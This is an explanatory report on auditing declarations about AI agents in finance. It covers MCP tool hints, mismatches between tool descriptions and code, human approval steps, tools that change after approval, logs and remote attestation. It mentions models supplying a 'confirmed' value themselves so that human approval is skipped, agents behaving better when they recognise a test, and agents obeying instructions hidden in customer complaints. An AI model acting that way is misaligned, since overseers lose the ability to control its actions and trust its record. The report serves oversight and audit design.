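Fines, insurance and whistleblower rewards work better when someone can show that a declaration is false. For an AI agent, much of the proof is in software: the tools the agent can call, the permissions on its credentials and the logs of what it did. Researchers have compared thousands of tool descriptions with the underlying code and found that the descriptions are often incomplete or wrong, so an auditor can't rely on them alone.

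### How tools describe themselves

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called a server offers one or more tools, each with a name, a list of inputs and a description in ordinary language. The application that runs the agent, called the host, passes this information, but not the tool's code, to the language model, which uses it to choose a tool. If the wholesaler bought its ledger tool from a vendor, the employee filling in the declaration would probably rely on the same description.

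Since March 2025, a server has also been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool.

| Hint | Meaning of "yes" | Default if the hint is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | Its changes may delete or overwrite things | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call has no further effect | No |
| Open-world | It deals with outside systems | Yes |

A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Hosts must therefore treat such labels, called hints, as untrusted unless they trust the server that supplies them, as the Model Context Protocol project explains on its blog. When developers first discussed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a host could use a hint it can't trust. The developers decided to let each host choose how much weight to give a hint. For a firm guarantee, the project recommends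 network controls or a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach.

Spahr-Summers's question applies to any self-attested answer. The protocol's defaults assume the worst when a tool has no hints, but they can't protect against a false "read-only" hint. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random and started 195 of them. Of the 2,766 tools those 195 servers offered, 58.8% had no hints.

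Even accurate hints would leave out the risk of combining tools. A tool that searches emails is fairly safe by itself, but much less so if the same agent can also read web pages written by strangers and send messages outside the company.

### When the description and the code disagree

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, compared the documentation of 10,240 MCP servers with their code. Their software traced which functions called which, a language model summarised what the code did and what it was documented to do, and a program measured how well the two agreed.

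| Match | Agreement | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Complete | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| Mostly | 80% to 100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| Partial | 40% to 80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Rare | Below 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

One server in the sample connects agents to a brokerage, Longport. Its documentation omits the functions that place and cancel orders, so a deployer could honestly declare that its agent only looks up information even though the agent can trade. Another server is described as read-only but contains a function that changes users' details.

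Popular servers have this problem too. Partial and rare matches made up 13.6% of servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars and five of the 19 servers with more than 10,000. All five were partial matches, though, and larger projects may have more functions to document.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of individual tools with their code. Of 19,200 tools extracted from 2,214 Python servers, 1,907 (9.93%) had a mismatch, and 775 servers (35%) had at least one such tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description to compare.

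In the most common mismatch, at 35.4% of cases, the description included a function that was missing from the code. Li and colleagues had ignored such cases because they were looking for hidden functions, but a missing function matters a great deal when it is a safeguard. According to its description, one tool for a trading exchange requires the user's explicit approval before each order goes through, but its code submits orders without asking for approval. A deployer that copied this description into its declaration would be claiming a control that doesn't exist.

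Both studies rely on language models to interpret code, and the wording of the question greatly affects how many mismatches the models find. Shi and colleagues tested this on 400 tools that people had also checked. When they asked the model only whether the description and code were consistent, it found 47% of the real mismatches. When they asked only whether the two were inconsistent, it found all of them, but about a fifth of its reports were false alarms. Their final method asked both questions, then used a third to settle disagreements. It found 97% of the mismatches, and 4% of its reports were false alarms. An auditor that used a language model to check declarations could miss half the false ones if it asked only whether each declaration was consistent with the code.

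The same hand checks suggest that mismatches are somewhat more common than the headline figure indicates. They found mismatches in five of 200 tools that the method had passed. If that rate holds for all the tools it passed, the method missed about 380 mismatched tools, and roughly 13% of tools with a description have a mismatch.

These figures don't measure how many deployers make false declarations, because the descriptions come from tool authors, who don't pay for extra controls if they admit that a tool is dangerous. A mismatch also doesn't show intent, because an author may have changed the code and forgotten to update the documentation. But the figures suggest how often an honest deployer could go wrong by trusting its vendors. If an agent used five tools from five unrelated servers, and each had a 9.93% chance of a mismatch, there would be a 41% chance that at least one description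 was wrong.

### Whether the software asks anyone

A deployer might also assume that its software asks a person before doing anything drastic. MCP's specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't settle which program has to ask. The server can ask the user through the host, or the host can ask on its own.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server, with a plausible range of 82% to 95%, based on a sample of 1,000 code repositories in the official MCP registry. They counted a tool as destructive if it could, for example, permanently delete data, send messages or move money. They also examined 41 popular open-source hosts and developer toolkits. Of these, 32 had no approval step by default, including all 16 toolkits, and in 39, labelling a tool destructive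 had no effect.

Some server authors leave out confirmation because they expect the host to request it, while toolkit makers leave it to whoever builds the application. Most of the toolkits let a developer add an approval step, so the wholesaler's agent may well have one, but only if someone at the company or its software supplier set it up. Yao and colleagues measured default settings, not actual deployments, so an auditor has to check each agent's configuration.

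The auditor should not assume that a log entry reading "confirmed" means a person approved the action. An estimated 8.9% of destructive tools run only if the call includes a confirmation value, but the language model can supply that value itself. In Yao and colleagues' trials, models did so when a user asked them to delete a note. A useful approval record has to identify the person who approved the action and come from a system the agent can't write to.

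If every host by default asked a person before running any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the share of application-tool pairs in which a destructive tool runs without enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But people would also have to approve so many harmless actions that they might stop reading the requests. Among tools that looked destructive but weren't, the share of pairs in which the host or server asks for approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

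### A profile that records where each answer came from

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, the September 2026 working draft that earlier sections drew on, proposes a testable declaration. Each profile covers one deployed agent, including its model, tools, credentials and settings. The claim is only that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated actions and under stated controls.

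*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also requires each important entry to be labelled as measured, read from the configuration, taken from a signed document, merely attested or absent. Suppose the wholesaler has redesigned its refund agent so that an employee must approve every refund. Part of the profile might look like this.

| Part of the profile | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
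| Autonomy tier | T2: a person approves every material action | Attested by a manager |
| Operating domain | Late or broken deliveries, existing account holders | Company document |
| Permitted actions | Read orders, draft refunds and replies | Configuration |
| Prohibited actions | Post to the ledger, change bank details | Company document |
| Control: off-switch | Stops the agent within a minute | Measured |
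| Control: alerts for unusual refunds | None given | Absent |

Readers can use the labels to see which answers to doubt. Here the wholesaler has tested its off-switch, but the only evidence that a person approves everything is one manager's statement. If the company's policy bans posting to the ledger while the agent's old credential still allows it, the profile has to show the conflict.

There are three levels of assurance:

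1. An asserted profile compiles the deployer's documents and settings without running any tests.
2. A validated profile adds tests that the deployer runs on its own agent.
3. A verified profile requires a qualified independent assessor to run the tests and sign the result.

Different parts of a profile can reach different levels, and the profile's overall level is the lowest of these. If an assessor had verified the refund agent's actions, controls and operating domain, but a manager had only asserted its autonomy tier, the whole profile would count as asserted. This stops a deployer from having only the easy parts checked and then advertising the agent as verified.

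Even the asserted level improves on a plain questionnaire, because whoever compiles it has to look at the agent's settings. That might have corrected the employee who scored the original refund agent's authority too low. But the same ambiguity remains, because the employee could still choose "write internal", which covers entries such as case notes, over "move funds" from the draft's twelve classes of action. A test would show which is right by giving the agent a refund to process and checking whether a payment left the company.

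The draft has no field results yet. Its first planned step is to test whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. One limitation it lists is that institutions and vendors have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. To counter this, it proposes basing the classification on evidence and treating claims without evidence as unprofiled. Whether that is enough is left for pilots to test.

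### Approval on paper and approval in practice

The refund agent's T2 entry is the hardest to check from its settings, because it depends on how carefully people review the refunds. The draft would move the agent up to T3 if its logs showed people approving refunds without considering them.

Suppose the log shows 4,000 approvals in a month. The employee rejected two, edited none and typically took three seconds. Two rejections don't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would reject only about four if one proposed refund in a thousand were wrong. The time is better evidence. Nobody can read a complaint and compare it with an order in three seconds, so the agent should move to T3.

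Once deployers know that auditors look at timing, they can change the timing. The wholesaler could disable the "approve" button for thirty seconds, and the log would look much better even if the employee spent those seconds on their phone.

The test with planted errors described earlier is harder to fake. The tester blocks any planted refund that the employee approves, so no money moves. Because the tester knows how many errors were planted, the result doesn't depend on how often the agent makes mistakes.

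If the employee catches six of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%, which is low enough to reject a claim of careful review. Telling a good reviewer from a mediocre one takes more planted errors. With a pass mark of 18 out of 20, someone who catches 50% of all errors would almost never pass, but someone who catches 80% would still pass about 21% of the time.

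The draft sets no pass mark and leaves that as an open research question. It also calls for labour protections and safeguards against using such tests to punish staff. These protections would also make the tests more accurate, because employees who could lose their jobs over a planted refund would have a strong reason to warn one another about tests.

Moving the agent to T3 changes what the wholesaler has to prove. Testers would check whether the agent asks for help at the right moments, how long a person takes to respond and what the agent does in the meantime. A higher tier isn't always more dangerous. According to the draft, an agent that works without approval but has a well-tested way of stopping safely may be safer than one that depends on an inattentive person. For the refund agent, the daily payment cap suggested earlier could protect the wholesaler better than an employee who approves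 everything.

### Changes after the signature

Some changes to an agent void its profile before it expires. In the draft's example, the vendor of a bank's payments agent releases a new model version, and the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent. This works only if the bank notices the change, and several recent studies suggest that deployers often wouldn't.

Suppose the wholesaler approves a refund tool that takes an order number and an amount. The vendor later adds an optional input for the account that receives the money. Every old request still works, but the agent can now send refunds to a stranger. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examined how MCP software handles an approved tool whose inputs widen like this. The protocol's own TypeScript and Python toolkits used the new definition without requiring new approval. The code editor VS Code kept existing approvals after the change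 because it identified each tool by its name.

The simplest solution is to store a digital fingerprint of the tool definition and ask for approval again whenever the definition changes. The fingerprint has to cover the whole definition. One security scanner fingerprinted only the description, so it gave no warning when a tool began accepting a wider range of inputs but kept the same description.

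A tool's behavior can also change while its definition stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers. In each of the ten repeats made after 22 days or more, the same seven tools behaved differently, yet every server still reported its original version number. One of the seven reports current conditions, so its answers should change. But an auditor who compared only version numbers would have missed the changes in all seven.

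It can also be difficult to find out how a tool was defined on the day a deployer signed the declaration. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) collected 72,606 version records from the public MCP registry and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. A scheme should therefore require deployers to keep a copy of every tool definition with the signed declaration.

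An authority could recheck the tools that have changed most often in the past, but it would miss most new changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tested this approach on 89 days of registry data. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught about 20% of the already-listed servers whose descriptions changed later, four times what a random 5% would be expected to catch. If newly listed servers are included, the share caught falls to about 10%. It would be better for the agent's own software to compare fingerprints every day and report any difference, so that detection doesn't depend on predicting which tools will change.

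### What logs and tests can miss

The deployer usually holds the logs, so it can edit them or leave things out. The profile's digital signatures would reveal changes made after signing, but not a log that was incomplete from the start. The wholesaler could send a fingerprint of each day's log to an outside party, which would expose later edits. Refunds the agent never logged would show up only in payment records, so the spot audit described earlier samples from those records.

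No log or test covers an agent that nobody has listed, and even a well-run company can find it difficult to list them all. According to the draft, 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on a single internal platform. The draft proposes giving such a platform its own profile, which would set limits for every agent built there. For example, the profile might state that the platform makes it technically impossible for any agent to move money. Testers would know what to look for, since a single agent moving money would disprove the claim. But a flaw in the platform would undermine every profile that relied on it, and the limits wouldn't apply to an agent that an employee built somewhere else.

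Some agents choose their tools while they run, so the deployer has no fixed list to declare. The draft allows this on a platform if the agent can choose only from a closed, controlled registry and the platform keeps a permanent record of which tools each session could use. If a company can't produce a list of an agent's tools when asked, the draft recommends close scrutiny, whatever tier the company claims.

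Tests have a different weakness, which is that an agent might recognise one and behave better than usual, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. The draft also leaves open how to keep tests trustworthy when this happens. Testers can make their cases resemble ordinary work and compare the results with logs from ordinary days. Permission checks are less exposed to this problem, because whether a credential can post to the ledger doesn't depend on whether the agent knows it is being tested.

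Confidentiality limits what others can verify. Realistic tests may contain customers' data, and a secret test loses much of its value once deployers have seen it. If only the assessor sees the evidence, outsiders have to trust the assessor's signed report.

The evidence is more fragmented when agents from different companies deal with one another. Reid and colleagues point out that these interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. If a restaurant's purchasing agent persuaded the wholesaler's refund agent to pay too much, the wholesaler's logs would show the messages but not the restaurant's instructions to its agent.

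### What remote attestation can prove

Remote attestation, the cryptographic proof mentioned at the start, can replace some of this trust in the deployer. It usually works in four steps:

1. Protected hardware in a computer calculates a fingerprint of the software as it loads.
2. The person checking sends the computer a fresh random number.
3. The hardware signs the number and the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified.
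4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

The random number prevents the deployer from replaying an old proof. If everything matches, the checker knows, without relying on the deployer's word, that a genuine chip loaded that exact software. The approved software could also sign each log entry as it wrote it, so that the wholesaler couldn't alter an entry without invalidating its signature.

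The technique can also link a test result to a particular model. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth, Marino and Beresford built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model inside protected hardware. An outsider could verify which model produced a score, while the model's owner and the tester kept the model and the questions secret from each other. This addresses part of the confidentiality problem, at least for tests that can run entirely inside the hardware.

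A valid proof doesn't mean the software is safe. If the approved version of the refund agent follows instructions hidden in a complaint, the hardware will still confirm that the wholesaler is running that version.

The proof also covers only what went into the fingerprint. Raising the $500 limit to $5,000 changes the fingerprint if the limit is part of the measured software, but if the agent reads the limit from a separate database, the wholesaler can raise it and the proof will look the same. A scheme that relied on attestation would therefore have to specify which settings the fingerprint must include. Tools and language models that run on other companies' computers need their own proofs.

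The hardware also cannot confirm that the wholesaler uses the agent as declared. For example, the company might run a second, undeclared agent on an ordinary server. The proof also depends on the chip's key staying secret, and the deployer may have physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail that extracted such keys from recent server processors by physically tapping the memory. If a deployer has a lot to gain from a false declaration, an authority that wants strong proof would do better to have an independent hosting company keep the machine.
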